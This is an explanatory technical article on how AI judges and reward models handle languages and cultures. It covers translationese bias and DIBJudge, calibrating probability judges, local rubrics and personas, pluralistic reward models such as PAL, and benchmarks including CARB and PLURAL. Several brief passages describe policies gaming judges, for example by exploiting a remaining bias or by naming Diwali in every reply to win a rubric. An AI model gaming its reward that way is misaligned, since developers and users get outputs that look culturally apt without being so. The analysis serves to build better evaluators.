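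That extra share may be too large. Before measuring perplexity, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite the answers in each judge's own style, and they couldn't check every rewrite by hand. Errors in the rewrites would make perplexity look less important and language more important.

A developer could also center a pairwise judge that reports probabilities, although neither study tests this. The judge would first compare English replies with their exact Hindi translations. If it gives the English version a 70% chance of being better, its log-odds are ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, when they should be 0. Subtracting 0.85 from the English reply's log-odds in later comparisons would lower a 60% chance of being better to 39%, so the Hindi reply would win.

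### A judge that outputs probabilities

TypeSafe AI's Jev returns a probability for each possible verdict instead of writing text. In *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?*, Liu, Fan and Fu (2026) tested the September 2026 version, which cost 1/61 to 1/31 as much as GPT-6.1. They gave Jev a right and a wrong answer to each of 311 exam questions in 23 languages and counted an answer as accepted if Jev gave it a probability above 0.5 of being right.

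Jev was too lenient in low-resource languages, where it accepted about 16% of the wrong answers after rejecting the same answers in English, compared with 2% for GPT-6.1. Qwen3.8 27B mostly made the opposite mistake, rejecting right answers that it had accepted in English. Whether scores should be corrected up or down therefore depends on the judge.

A different threshold for each language might help Jev. In a test of whether answers were faithful to their sources, it separated faithful from unfaithful sentences almost as well as Qwen (AUC 0.81 versus 0.82). But at a threshold of 0.5, its accuracy was 69%, versus 74% for Qwen, which suggests that 0.5 was the wrong threshold for Jev. Liu and colleagues did not calibrate a threshold for each language.

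Jev's probabilities also need calibrating for each task. When Jev gave a verdict a probability of at least 90%, it was right 98% of the time on the exam questions, 84% when comparing two replies and 63% when grading from 1 to 5. These figures combine all the languages, so they don't show whether a 90% probability is as reliable in Yoruba as in French.

### Training a judge to ignore traces of translation

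If judges reward translated text, adjusting scores by a constant for each language can't solve the problem, because one Hindi reply may read like a translation and another may not. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, trained a judge called DIBJudge to ignore translationese.

Their test pairs a human-written text with a back-translated version, which a translation model has put into another language and back again. The judge compares the two in both orders, and only verdicts that stay the same count:

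bias = consistent choices of the machine version / all consistent choices

If a judge is consistent on 160 pairs and picks the machine version in 40 of them, its bias is 0.25.

Zhang and colleagues suspected that two cues influence judges. The first is how close a text is to English inside the model, measured at each layer as the cosine similarity between the text's activations and the average for English text. The second is how predictable the text is from an English source, measured as the average negative log-probability per token after the model has read an English translation. Judges chose the machine version more often when it was closer to English or more predictable than the human one. This is a correlation, and an appendix describes the relationship with closeness to English as running the other way.

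DIBJudge has a small encoder that turns the text into two representations. The judge reads only the first, which should hold what it needs for a verdict. The second should absorb the two suspected cues, and the developer discards it after training. The loss has four terms:

loss = task + β · compression + γ · cues + λ · overlap

The task term rewards the correct verdict from the kept representation. It's the same loss as in ordinary fine-tuning.

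The compression term penalizes the kept representation for carrying information. The encoder draws each number in the representation from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the penalty for that number is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). A number with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every text carries no information and adds no penalty. One with μ = 2 and σ = 0.5 adds about 2.3, so it has to improve the verdict enough to offset that penalty.

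The cue term trains the discarded representation on two side tasks, which are to match a text with its back-translation and to predict roughly how probable the text is under the model.

The overlap term penalizes covariance between the two representations, which is meant to remove from the kept one any information that the discarded one holds. It only detects linear relationships. For example, if x is distributed symmetrically around zero, x and x² have zero covariance even though x determines x².

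### What DIBJudge gained

In the main comparison, bias fell from 0.247 with ordinary fine-tuning to 0.168 with compression alone and 0.083 with the full method. Accuracy also improved. The version built on Qwen3 8B scored 91.4% on M-RewardBench and 87.5% on MM-Eval, compared with 88.6% and 85.3% for mR3, which has the same base model and training data. Removing the cues doesn't seem to have made the judge less sensitive to language errors. The judge scored 74.2% on MM-Eval's test of words from the wrong language, compared with 67.3% for mR3.

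The bias figures are harder to trust because they vary widely between tests. The full method has a bias of 0.083 in the main comparison, but 0.031 and 0.147 in two others that test the effect of removing parts of it. Removing both side tasks gives a bias of 0.421 in one of these and 0.039 in the other. The overlap term by itself also reduces bias to 0.053, which doesn't fit the explanation of why the method works, because nothing then trains the discarded representation to hold the cues.

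Zhang and colleagues report the strongest improvements in low-resource languages, but in their detailed results for two of the three datasets, those languages have the smallest percentage reductions.

| Dataset and languages | Ordinary fine-tuning | DIBJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Aya (open questions), high-resource | 0.103 | 0.043 |
| Aya, mid-resource | 0.138 | 0.055 |
| Aya, low-resource | 0.266 | 0.164 |
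| Belebele (reading), high-resource | 0.074 | 0.012 |
| Belebele, mid-resource | 0.085 | 0.013 |
| Belebele, low-resource | 0.117 | 0.097 |

### Whether back-translation is a fair stand-in

The figures in the table come from a version of the test in which the machine text also contains a factual or logical error. A judge that picks the machine text may prefer translationese or may have missed the error. Random guessing would score about 0.5, close to the untrained model's 0.472 in Yoruba. In two of the three published examples, the supposed machine text is the human text with an error inserted and shows no sign of translation.

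In the other version of the test, both texts are correct. Guessing would again give 0.5, so a bias of 0.25 would mean that the judge usually preferred the human text. A fall to 0.08 would mean a stronger preference for human writing, which is useful if the human text is better. But no native speakers confirm that it is, and some of the "human" texts are themselves translations. Belebele, for example, contains the same passages in 122 languages.

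Back-translated text also differs from the translationese that policies produce. In one published Chinese example, the back-translated question replaces the everyday words for "wasting time" with literary ones. A policy trained mostly on English is more likely to carry over English phrasing, as the Estonian support agent did with "Harald siin". A better test would compare replies that native speakers find natural with replies that have the same content but sound translated to them.

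Zhang and colleagues tested DIBJudge only on fixed texts, and Zhou and colleagues tested centering the same way. Neither team trained a policy against its corrected judge, so it's unknown whether a policy would learn to exploit some other bias instead.

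## Giving the judge local rubrics and cultural context

The easiest way to give a judge cultural facts, such as that people in Tokyo don't tip, is to put them in its prompt. A correction for language can't supply these facts. Prompting works for AI judges, which follow written instructions, but not for ordinary reward models, which see only the user's prompt and the reply.

### Four kinds of context

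A developer can add cultural context in four ways. The examples are for a user in South Korea.

| Added to the prompt | Example | Source of the local knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| The country | "The user is in South Korea." | The judge |
| A persona | "Grade this as a Korean person would." | The judge |
| Facts | "In Korea, a guest calls a friend's mother *eomeoni* ('mother')." | The prompt |
| A local rubric | "For a 5, the reply must call the host *eomeoni*." | The prompt |

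Naming the country or assigning a persona helps only if the judge has already learned Korean manners and applies them. Cultural facts and local rubrics supply that knowledge, but someone has to write them. A rubric also specifies how much each mistake should count, which facts alone leave to the judge.

### One request under two rubrics

One of the prompt templates in MENLO, the collection by Whitehouse and colleagues, asks how to politely request a second helping at a friend's family gathering. Suppose the friend is Korean and his mother, Kim Younghee, is serving the food. Here are two invented replies:

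- **Reply A:** "Eomeoni, jeongmal masisseoyo. Jogeum deo juseyo." ("Mother, this is really delicious. Please give me a little more.")
- **Reply B:** "Kim Younghee-ssi, jogeum deo juseyo." ("Ms. Kim Younghee, please give me a little more.")

The generic rubric below condenses MENLO's rubric for politeness. The local one is invented.

| Grade | Generic rubric | Local rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The tone suits the situation perfectly | Calls the host *eomeoni*, uses a polite verb ending and compliments the food |
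| 3 | No serious errors, but not the most suitable level of politeness | Uses a polite verb ending but no form of address |
| 1 | The tone doesn't suit the situation | Uses a casual verb ending or calls the host by name |

A judge that applies only American manners could give both replies a 5 under the generic rubric, since "Ms. Kim" sounds respectful. Under the local rubric, A gets a 5 and B gets a 1, because a name followed by *-ssi* suits a colleague but is rude to a friend's mother.

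### MENLO's test of rubrics

Each MENLO rubric covers one type of question, such as humor or politeness, and is the same for all 47 language varieties. Whitehouse and colleagues had eight models grade replies twice, once with these rubrics and once with only the names of the five grades, from "major failure" to "excellent".

The table averages their results. Macro-F1 measures how well a judge assigns the exact grade. It averages the separate F1 scores for the five grades, so a rare grade counts as much as a common one.

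| How the judge grades | Macro-F1, without → with rubric | Preference accuracy, without → with rubric |
|---|---|---|
| One reply at a time | 22.3 → 26.5 | 39.0% → 41.5% |
| Two replies side by side | 35.2 → 35.9 | 55.8% → 56.8% |

Rubrics helped most when the judge saw one reply at a time. GPT-4.1 gained the most, with its macro-F1 rising from 22.3 to 32.2. In pairwise judging, the average gain was 1 point or less, and three of the eight models had a lower macro-F1 with the rubric. Showing the judge a second reply improved preference accuracy by about 15 points, far more than any rubric did.

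The test shows that a judge benefits from knowing what each grade means. None of these rubrics contains facts about a particular place, so the test doesn't show what a local rubric would add.

### Country names and personas

Ayad and colleagues also used their CuBEs scenarios to test whether AI judges adapt to the country where a scenario is set. Annotators in the 12 countries had each judged whether the AI system misbehaved in 31 scenarios, answering yes, partly or no. In one scenario, a user in the Philippines blames an illness on *usog*, a folk belief. The AI system rejects this explanation but helps the user keep a log for a doctor. The annotators had to decide whether that help encouraged a delusion.

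The scenarios covered 11 such questions, and only one got the same majority answer in every country. When a scenario involved a stereotype, majorities in Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria said the system had stereotyped people, while majorities elsewhere said "partly" or "no".

Four AI judges then answered the same questions. Gemini 3 Flash matched the national majority 67.7% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.63, about the same as Claude Opus 4.5's. The judges tended to give similar verdicts for every country, even where local opinion differed. Some of the mismatch is unavoidable, since annotators in countries such as France barely agreed with one another.

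The study criticizes "culture-blind" judges but doesn't compare judges with and without cultural context, so it can't show whether the context helped. Ayad and colleagues did remove the country from the scenarios they used to test other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 8.8 out of 10 for political bias without a country and 2.7 with one. But removing the country changes the whole conversation, including the tested model's behavior, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect on the judge.

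The evidence on personas is better, though it comes from judging images. In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked five American and five Chinese annotators questions of taste about 626 images of food, fashion and architecture. Convenience-store food, for example, suggests low quality to many Americans but fresh, reliable meals to many people in China. The two groups' ratings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.12.

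Six AI judges, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, were each given a cultural persona and rated the same images from 1 to 5. Their ratings differed from those of annotators from the culture in the image by an average of 0.81 points when the persona matched that culture and 1.09 points when it didn't. Describing the persona in more detail or writing the prompt in Chinese made little difference.

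Even with personas, the judges rarely gave low ratings. On the 213 images that Americans rated 2 or lower, at most 27% of a judge's ratings were that low, even with the most effective American persona. On Chinese images, five of the six judges stayed closer to the Chinese ratings even when told to answer as Americans. This may be partly because the judges tend to rate high, and the Chinese annotators gave higher ratings than the Americans to most of the disputed images. Adding five rated examples to the prompt made the tilt worse, whichever group had rated them.

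### Checking a reply against a stated norm

Judges do better when someone has already identified the norm. In *The Culture Within* (2026), two AI judges were given the country and a documented local norm, then decided whether a reply followed it. They agreed with about 86% of 105 human labels. Each judge matched the majority label on 18 of the 20 replies that three people had labeled.

The human annotators saw the same norm as the judges, so the test measures how well judges apply the norm, not whether the norm is true. The judges were also stricter, accepting about 49% of the replies compared with 59% for the annotators.

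Developers can get a first draft of such norms from a language model. For *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a model with web search proposed local sensitivities in ten countries, and two native speakers per country helped select 20 for each. In France, for example, chrysanthemums signify death, so they make a poor thank-you gift. The team hid these sensitivities in ordinary requests and used GPT-5.2 to judge whether the responding model had detected them. GPT-5.2's judgments matched those of human annotators 87.6% of the time.

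Finding a problem that nobody has listed is much harder. For *JuICE* (2026), native speakers and AI judges marked cultural and linguistic errors in 1,050 replies written for the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh, and native speakers checked all the marked errors. One story set in Indonesia described jasmine as a pleasant city smell, although Indonesian readers associate it with funerals. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached an F1 of only 0.51 at finding the errors. Detection of the subtler kinds of error improved when the prompt included definitions and examples of them.

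### Putting the answer in each criterion

*Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee et al., 2026) puts the facts in the rubric. Native-speaking experts wrote 70 prompts in Egyptian Arabic and 33 in Iraqi Arabic, each with its own rubric. They had to include the answer in every factual criterion. For example, they would write "Mentions that the capital of Canada is Ottawa" instead of "Mentions the capital of Canada".

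One Iraqi prompt asks for the everyday names of the 25,000- and 10,000-dinar banknotes. These names come from the colors red and green. Meta's model Muse Spark failed every criterion.

| Criterion | Possible points | Points received |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the "red" name for the 25,000 note | +10 | 0 |
| Gives the "green" name for the 10,000 note | +10 | 0 |
| Explains that the names come from the colors | +8 | 0 |
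| Keeps to the two notes in the question | +5 | 0 |
| Uses natural Iraqi dialect | +4 | 0 |
| Six errors, such as using the word for 250 dinars as the name of the 25,000 note | −2 to −6 each | −26 |

The score is the total divided by the maximum of 37 points, or −26/37 = −70%.

Five AI judges applied the rubrics to 302 replies, skipping those by models from their own company. GPT-5.4 was the most accurate, differing from the expert's score by an average of 10.2 percentage points. Grok 4.3 was the least accurate, at 13.0. Four of the five judges were too generous, by 2.0 to 6.6 points on average, and all five made larger errors on cultural prompts than on linguistic ones. Some criteria, such as whether the dialect sounds natural, still depend on the judge's own knowledge.

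Abdoli and colleagues didn't test the judges without the expert rubrics, so we don't know how much the rubrics helped. The design also makes judging easier than it would be in training, because experts wrote the penalties after reading each reply and listed only errors they had found in it. A judge could therefore match the expert on all the penalties by confirming every listed error, without knowing any Arabic.

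During training, the policy keeps writing new replies, and experts can't write penalties for each one. Only the positive criteria carry over to new replies, and with those alone the Muse Spark reply would score 0 instead of −70%. The policy would then receive no penalty for inventing names for the banknotes. A developer could partly solve this by adding a fixed list of common mistakes to each rubric.

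Writing one rubric per prompt, as with the Arabic rubrics, is also a lot of work, because a training set of 10,000 prompts would need 10,000 rubrics. Writing one per question type would take fewer. MENLO has seven types of question about local tone and local facts, so covering each type in all 47 varieties would take 329 local rubrics. Some researchers train reward models to write cultural criteria, which would reduce the work, but local people would still have to check the criteria.

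### When a rubric doesn't help enough

An AI judge may not apply a rubric the way people do. In *DIWALI*, Sahoo, Brahma and Desarkar (2025) asked seven small models to adapt American mathematics problems for Indian readers. Two AI judges, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, then graded the results for cultural relevance from 0 to 5. Under the rubric, a problem in which only the names had changed should get a 2.

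Five Indian raters gave the models average scores between 0.75 and 2.68. The AI judges' averages were between 2.71 and 3.56, and each model scored 0.5 to 2.5 points higher with the judges than with the raters. Sahoo and colleagues suspect that swapped names raised the judges' scores. In one adaptation, Billy selling DVDs on a Tuesday became Rohan selling CDs on Diwali, but nothing else connected the story to the festival.

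The rubric may be part of the problem. The human raters' instructions list changing Gretchen to Ramesh as an example of a 2, but changing Harry and James to Rohan and Vijay as an example of a 5, apparently because nothing else in that problem needed to change. The judges' version also reserves a 5 for problems that need no further improvement, so a judge could reasonably give a high score when only the names have been changed.

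The judges also ranked the models differently from the human raters, so subtracting a constant from the judges' scores wouldn't solve the problem. Both judges put Mistral 7B's adaptations first, while the human raters put them fourth. One of the judges was Mistral 7B itself, which may have favored its own style.

These judges are small and old, but a larger one had a similar problem. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash and a human graded 1,238 replies on four criteria. On two of the criteria, the human gave an average of 0.05 points, while Gemini gave more than 0.5.

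### Stereotypes and disagreements within a country

If a rubric rewards local references, a policy can score well by mentioning Diwali in every reply. MENLO's rubric for local facts partly guards against this by giving the lowest grade to replies that explain basic local knowledge to locals. Whitehouse and colleagues still suspect that their judges favor a caricature of native style.

Rubrics can also be too rigid. The Korean rubric above requires a compliment and a formal tone, but a family that has known the guest since childhood might find both stiff. A better version would state when these requirements apply and accept other polite replies.

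A country is often too broad a unit. When Gemma 2 2B adapted food references for India, most came from Uttar Pradesh, Madhya Pradesh, Maharashtra and Punjab, and none came from the northeastern states. Sahoo and colleagues' raters, each from a different state, also disagreed. The rater from Mumbai gave Llama 3.2 3B's adaptations an average score of 1.26, while the rater from Delhi gave them 2.48. With only one rater per state, the difference could reflect personal taste as easily as region.

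Who writes the rubric matters too. Per reply, experts in the Arabic study recorded real local terms attached to the wrong thing about 117 times as often in Iraqi Arabic as in Egyptian. They recorded invented facts, which leave less room for judgment, only 1.7 times as often. Abdoli and colleagues don't attribute the difference to the models alone, because they found that the Egyptian experts were more lenient.

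If one country's expert writes a strict rubric, that country's replies are at a disadvantage when a developer applies the same threshold everywhere. Stricter criteria can also change which reply wins. Having at least two experts review each rubric, and having experts from different places grade some of the same replies, would show how much the scores depend on who wrote the rubric.

Finally, the developer has to know which place's rubric to use, and a question about tipping in Spanish may not show which country the user is in. The rubric for such questions could reward replies that ask where the user is or give the answer for both Mexico and Spain.

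## Reward models that predict preferences by country or culture

A reward model can learn a place's standards from local people's choices, so no one has to write them down in a local rubric. This only works if the model can give the same reply different scores in different places.

### What a single score does to disagreement

Suppose 70% of annotators in Country A and 30% in Country B prefer reply 1 to reply 2. If a share p of the labels favors reply 1 and the model scores it Δ points higher, the average Bradley-Terry loss is

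loss = −p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ)

This is lowest when σ(Δ) = p, which means Δ = ln[p / (1 − p)]. A model trained on Country A alone would learn a difference of +0.85, and one trained on Country B alone would learn −0.85. If the developer pools equal numbers of labels from each, p is 50% and the difference is zero, so the model scores the replies as equally good, which isn't true in either country. If Country A supplies 80% of the labels, p is 62% and the difference is +0.49, so users in Country B get the reply that most of them like less.

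This happens only when the text doesn't reveal the country, as when Mexicans and Spaniards ask the same question in Spanish.

When there are more than two replies, pooling can also make the order of two replies depend on which others the developer included. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, cites a proof that standard training on pooled preferences acts like a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for every rival a voter ranks below it. Suppose 55 of 100 people rank three replies 1, 2, 3 from best to worst, and the other 45 rank them 2, 3, 1. Reply 1 gets 110 points and reply 2 gets 145, so reply 2 wins even though 55 people prefer reply 1. Without reply 3, reply 1 would win 55 to 45.

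### Scores that depend on the place or the person

The simplest alternative is to give the reward model the locale ℓ as a third input:

r(x, y, ℓ)

The developer can write the locale as a line of text before the prompt or use it to choose an adapter. Training uses the ordinary preference loss, with each pair labeled by its annotator's locale. In the example, the model could then learn +0.85 for Country A and −0.85 for Country B. The model still scores responses the same way for everyone in a country, so it always favors the response the local majority prefers.

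A more flexible design learns a few basic reward functions v₁ to v_K that everyone shares, and gives each person or group n a set of weights:

rₙ(x, y) = wₙ₁v₁(x, y) + … + wₙ_K v_K(x, y)

Suppose v₁ rewards respect for parents and v₂ rewards independence. Someone asks whether to move out, and v₁ scores two replies 2 and 0.5, while v₂ scores them 0 and 1.5. A person who gives v₁ a weight of 0.8 and v₂ a weight of 0.2 scores the replies 1.6 and 0.7, while a person with the opposite weights scores them 0.4 and 1.3. Real learned functions seldom have such clear meanings. For a new person, only a few weights need to be estimated, and Freedman cites a study in which ten comparisons were enough.

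Freedman uses this design to adapt to changing values. The basic functions stay fixed while new annotators get new weights, and the annotators' personal reward models vote on candidate replies. The weights can be negative, so one person can dislike what another values. In the simulated data, the weight on equality centers on −1.0 for 16th-century traditionalists and +1.2 for 21st-century progressives. Because the annotators are simulated, the experiment tests the mechanism but not whether real groups differ this way.

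PAL, from Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, replaces the weighted scores with distances. Each person i has an ideal point aᵢ, which is a weighted average of K shared prototypes, and prefers whichever reply is closer to it:

P(i prefers y₁ to y₂) = h(‖f(x, y₂) − f(aᵢ)‖² − ‖f(x, y₁) − f(aᵢ)‖²)

Here f is a learned map into a space where distance reflects preference, and h turns the difference between the squared distances into a probability. If the squared distances are 1 for y₁ and 4 for y₂ and h is the logistic function, the person prefers y₁ with 95% probability.

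PAL worked well when its developers created the disagreement by adding color filters to images and giving two groups of users opposite tastes in color. It predicted 95.2% of the choices, compared with 75.4% for a model with a single set of preferences. On real people's preferences between summaries, PAL's accuracy was 59.3% with one prototype and 59.7% with five.

Chen and colleagues blame how researchers collected the summary data. Annotators followed a strict rubric, and the project kept only those who agreed with the researchers. The HelpSteer3 and MENLO teams also took steps to raise agreement, which may likewise have removed some of the differences that a culture-specific reward model has to learn.

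### Matching the spread of opinion without group labels

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, don't use countries or annotators' identities. They train a set of reward functions whose disagreements match those of the annotators. If function j has weight αⱼ, the predicted share of people who prefer y₁ is

p̂ = Σⱼ αⱼ · 1[rⱼ(x, y₁) > rⱼ(x, y₂)]

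The bracket equals 1 if function j prefers y₁ and 0 otherwise. The training objective is to minimize the average of (p̂ − p)², where p is the real share of people who prefer y₁. If that share is 70%, a single function's best estimate is p̂ = 1, which gives an error of 0.09. With three equally weighted functions, two of which prefer y₁, the error is 0.001.

The set can be small, since Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of functions needed for an average error of ε is at most proportional to 1/ε. In a simple version of the argument, k annotators are drawn at random and their own reward functions form the set. If p is the share of all annotators who prefer y₁, the share in the sample has a variance of p(1 − p)/k. This is at most 1/(4k), so 25 functions are enough for an average error of 0.01.

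Real annotators' reward functions are unknown, so the team trains the models one at a time. The first learns the vote shares, and each later one learns what the set still gets wrong. On four datasets, two to four models built on Llama 3 8B had a lower error than the best possible single function. This baseline is easy to beat because the single function has to treat every preference as unanimous. An ordinary reward model can express a 70% preference as a score difference of 0.85, but a policy trained against it is still rewarded for moving toward the majority's reply. The set of functions is designed to prevent this.

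The method doesn't identify which reward function represents Japan. Suppose half of all annotators prefer the formal reply on one question, and half prefer the religious reply on another. The vote shares would be the same whether the same people hold both preferences or the two are unrelated. To serve Japanese users, a developer would have to compare each function with labels from Japanese annotators or let users choose a function.

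These designs therefore suit different goals. A locale input lets a developer steer replies by country, while a calibrated set is better for showing the range of opinion. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) separates what a model should do with disagreement from whose judgments count, which may be those of a whole population, a country or a subgroup. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports that training results also depend on who rates the replies, what scale they use and how the developer combines conflicting ratings.

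### CARB, a test of cultural judgment

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a benchmark that tests whether reward models recognize culturally correct replies. It has 8,576 prompts about ten cultures in four domains: everyday knowledge, values, safety, and language such as idioms. Each prompt comes with one right reply and three wrong ones, so random guessing is right 25% of the time.

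For most of the knowledge questions, strong language models wrote the right reply using a reference text about the culture. Models from a wider pool wrote the wrong replies using references about other cultures. The task in one Chinese prompt is to identify the true claims about Chinese etiquette. According to the right reply, people see tipping as demeaning because it's what a superior does for an inferior. In two of the wrong replies, tipping is a normal way to show appreciation.

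This method produces many plausible mistakes with little effort, but a judge may also score points by recognizing the stronger writer. The human checks don't show whether this happens. Students compared samples of the replies with the reference texts, and their agreement was 72% on whether the right replies were appropriate and 81% on whether the wrong ones were false.

CARB also equates cultures with languages. It treats Spain and Mexico as one culture, the United States and Britain as another, and Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Jordan as a third. A judge that treats Mexicans as Spaniards could therefore still get a high score.

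The best model tested, a 2025 version of Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters, chose the right reply 76.5% of the time. The best reward model with a scoring head, Skywork Gemma 2 27B, reached 73.0%. Values were the hardest domain and safety the easiest. Zhang and colleagues also report that CARB predicts the cultural quality of trained policies better than M-RewardBench does.

### Cultural content or surface cues

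A high score doesn't show why a judge chose a reply. To find out, Zhang and colleagues altered the correct replies in four ways, using 100 CARB examples each for Arabic, Chinese and Spanish cultures.

| Change | Example | Desired effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the cultural content | Chinese people value individualism, not collectivism | Large |
| Remove the culture's name | "The Chinese" becomes "people" | Small |
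| Translate the reply | Chinese becomes Spanish | Small |
| Rephrase the reply | Same meaning in other words | Small |

Of the ten models tested, the three with the best CARB results in their groups reacted most to the cultural content, while the other seven reacted more to surface changes. A policy trained with one of these seven might learn to mention the country's name more often without describing its customs accurately.

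Some reaction to the surface changes is reasonable, though. A reply about "people" is less clear than one about Chinese people, and a user who asks a question in Chinese probably doesn't want an answer in Spanish. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge both points. For the five AI judges, they measured the probability each judge assigned to a reply, not the verdict it would give. The two measures were correlated (0.53 to 0.71) but not interchangeable.

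### Think-as-Locals

Zhang and colleagues then trained AI judges to write their own criteria before choosing between two replies, a method they call Think-as-Locals. For an ordinary conversation, the judge lists criteria, weights them, explains the weights, compares the replies and chooses one. For mathematics or code, it solves the problem first. The prompt has no field for a locale, so the judge has to infer the culture from the question and replies.

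The judge learns by GRPO, with a reward in two parts. The first is +1 if the verdict matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. The second measures how much the written criteria and comparison help the judge reach the correct verdict:

criteria reward = log P(correct verdict | question, replies, reasoning) − log P(correct verdict | question, replies)

The log-probabilities are averages over the tokens of the verdict. If the judge gives the correct verdict a probability of 50% without the reasoning and 80% with it, the criteria reward is ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47. If the reasoning lowers the probability to 30%, the reward is −0.51.

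Neither part checks whether the criteria are true. A false claim about Japanese manners earns a reward if it leads to the labeled answer, so native speakers would have to check the criteria before a developer relied on them.

The published example doesn't show much culture-specific reasoning either. The question is which observation about Chinese etiquette is accurate. One reply is that guests usually arrive on time, and the other is that they often arrive slightly late. The untrained judge chose the second, while the trained judge correctly chose the first. But the trained judge's criteria were accuracy (60%), relevance (30%) and completeness (10%), which would suit a question about any country. It stated the fact about Chinese guests only when it compared the replies.

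### How much of the gain comes from the data

Think-as-Locals raised Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB from 62.6% to 78.8%, above the 76.0% of the much larger Qwen3. Zhang and colleagues also retrained RM-R1 on the same data. RM-R1, which has the same base model and also reasons before giving a verdict, reached 75.5%. If both methods started from 62.6%, about 13 of the 16 points Think-as-Locals gained came from features the two methods share, probably mainly the training data.

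That data closely resembles the test. Of roughly 34,650 training examples, the team set aside 15,459 while building CARB. These were made by the same process as the test questions but don't include them, so a judge can learn how CARB's right replies usually differ from its wrong ones, as well as facts about the cultures. Another 11,865 come from CARE, which covers the same three cultures as the test.

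The team repeated the training on three other base models from 2024.

| Base model | CARB, before → after | M-RewardBench, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 62.6% → 78.8% | 77.1% → 80.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.0% → 66.7% | 75.3% → 82.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.7% → 49.9% | 66.8% → 74.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 40.1% → 46.6% | 58.5% → 65.8% |

Gemma, Llama and Mistral gained about as much on M-RewardBench, which doesn't test culture, as on CARB, so they may just have become better judges overall. Only Qwen gained much more on CARB. Testing the trained judges on CARB's Thai or Korean questions would help show whether they had learned to reason about unfamiliar cultures. Testing them on questions written by native speakers would show whether the gain extends to questions constructed differently from CARB's.

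### Preference data from a values survey

Collecting preferences in dozens of countries is expensive, but social scientists have already surveyed people there about their values. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) turned answers from the Integrated Values Survey, which covers 156,658 people in 92 countries, into preference pairs. The first release has about 500,000 pairs, based on answers from 100 people in each of 20 countries.

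The team kept only questions about what people think is right or important, such as the place of family and work in life. They gave a language model each person's answers and some demographic details, and it wrote realistic requests for advice, each with one reply that fit the person's answers and one that didn't. A second step expanded the replies to the length of ordinary chatbot answers. All the text is in English, which separates values from language but leaves out polite forms and other local wording.

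Agarwal and colleagues tuned one Llama 3.1 8B policy for each of five countries, training directly on that country's preference pairs without a separate reward model. The same pairs could train a reward model that takes locale as an input, but the experiment doesn't show how well that would work.

To test the policies, the team used 900 dilemmas based on GLOBE, a separate study of managers' values. GPT-5 Mini graded each policy's replies on nine cultural dimensions, and the team compared the averages with the country's GLOBE scores. Tuning reduced the average error by 15.7% for Japan and 27.7% for India, with the other countries in between. Naming the country in the prompt reduced it by at most 6.3%. The survey answers themselves seem to matter, because in a comparison for India with equal amounts of data, PLURAL pairs reduced the error by 18.1% and pairs based on invented personas by 7.0%.

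People in three countries also compared the tuned policy with the original Llama without knowing which was which. They chose the tuned policy with a probability of 0.72 in India, 0.58 in Brazil and 0.71 in Japan. The Brazilian result wasn't significantly different from chance. The probabilities against a policy tuned on the Community Alignment data were 0.62 in India and 0.52 in Brazil, and only the Indian result was significant.

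These ratings probably overstate the difference that users would notice, because the 36 prompts were those on which GPT-5 Mini's scores for the two policies differed most. The evaluators also judged which reply was more "typical of values commonly held" in their country, not which they preferred. A young Indian might recognize one reply as more typically Indian but prefer the other.

The tuned policies also differed much less than the countries did. They preserved only about 18% of the variation between the countries' GLOBE profiles, or 30% when the team trained them to imitate the preferred replies without using the rejected ones. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a general move away from Llama's original values that happens to suit several countries. Asking Indians to choose between the Indian and Japanese policies would be a stricter test.

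### Knowing where the user is

A developer can attach a locale to every prompt during training, but the policy's input must include it too. For example, the policy might receive only "How much should I tip?" while the reward model applies Japanese standards half the time and American standards the other half. The policy would then learn from the average of the two scores, much as it would from a pooled reward model.

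Once the chatbot is in use, the locale has to come from account settings, an internet address or something the user has said. Let q be the probability that it's right. If Countries A and B have equal numbers of users, the locally preferred reply suits this share of them:

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

Suppose replies tailored to a user's locale suit 70% of people if the locale is always right and 50% if it's right half the time. Suppose also that a third reply, which explains both countries' customs, suits 65% of people in each country. Tailored replies would then suit more people only if the locale is right more than 87.5% of the time. Wrong guesses would also mostly affect travelers and migrants, who may already find that products don't suit them.

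Personal weights avoid treating everyone in a country alike, but they raise a privacy problem. Ten comparisons about family, religion or politics may be enough to estimate a person's weights, which could reveal views the person never stated. A country label reveals much less. Halpern and colleagues' method needs only the share of annotators who prefer each reply for training, so the developer doesn't have to keep a record of who chose what.

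### Stereotypes and harmful majorities

A reward model that scores replies for a whole country can treat the country's average opinion as the only correct one. One CARB question asks the model to answer as a Japanese person and rate, from 1 to 10, whether science and technology make life healthier and easier. The correct reply agrees strongly, in line with the survey's figure of 8 for Japan, and the three wrong replies are skeptical. Many Japanese people are skeptical, but a reward model trained on such questions learns to mark their view as culturally wrong.

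Smaller groups only partly solve this. Halpern and colleagues point out that annotators who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a policy can stereotype people by always giving the national average, or erase real differences by ignoring it.

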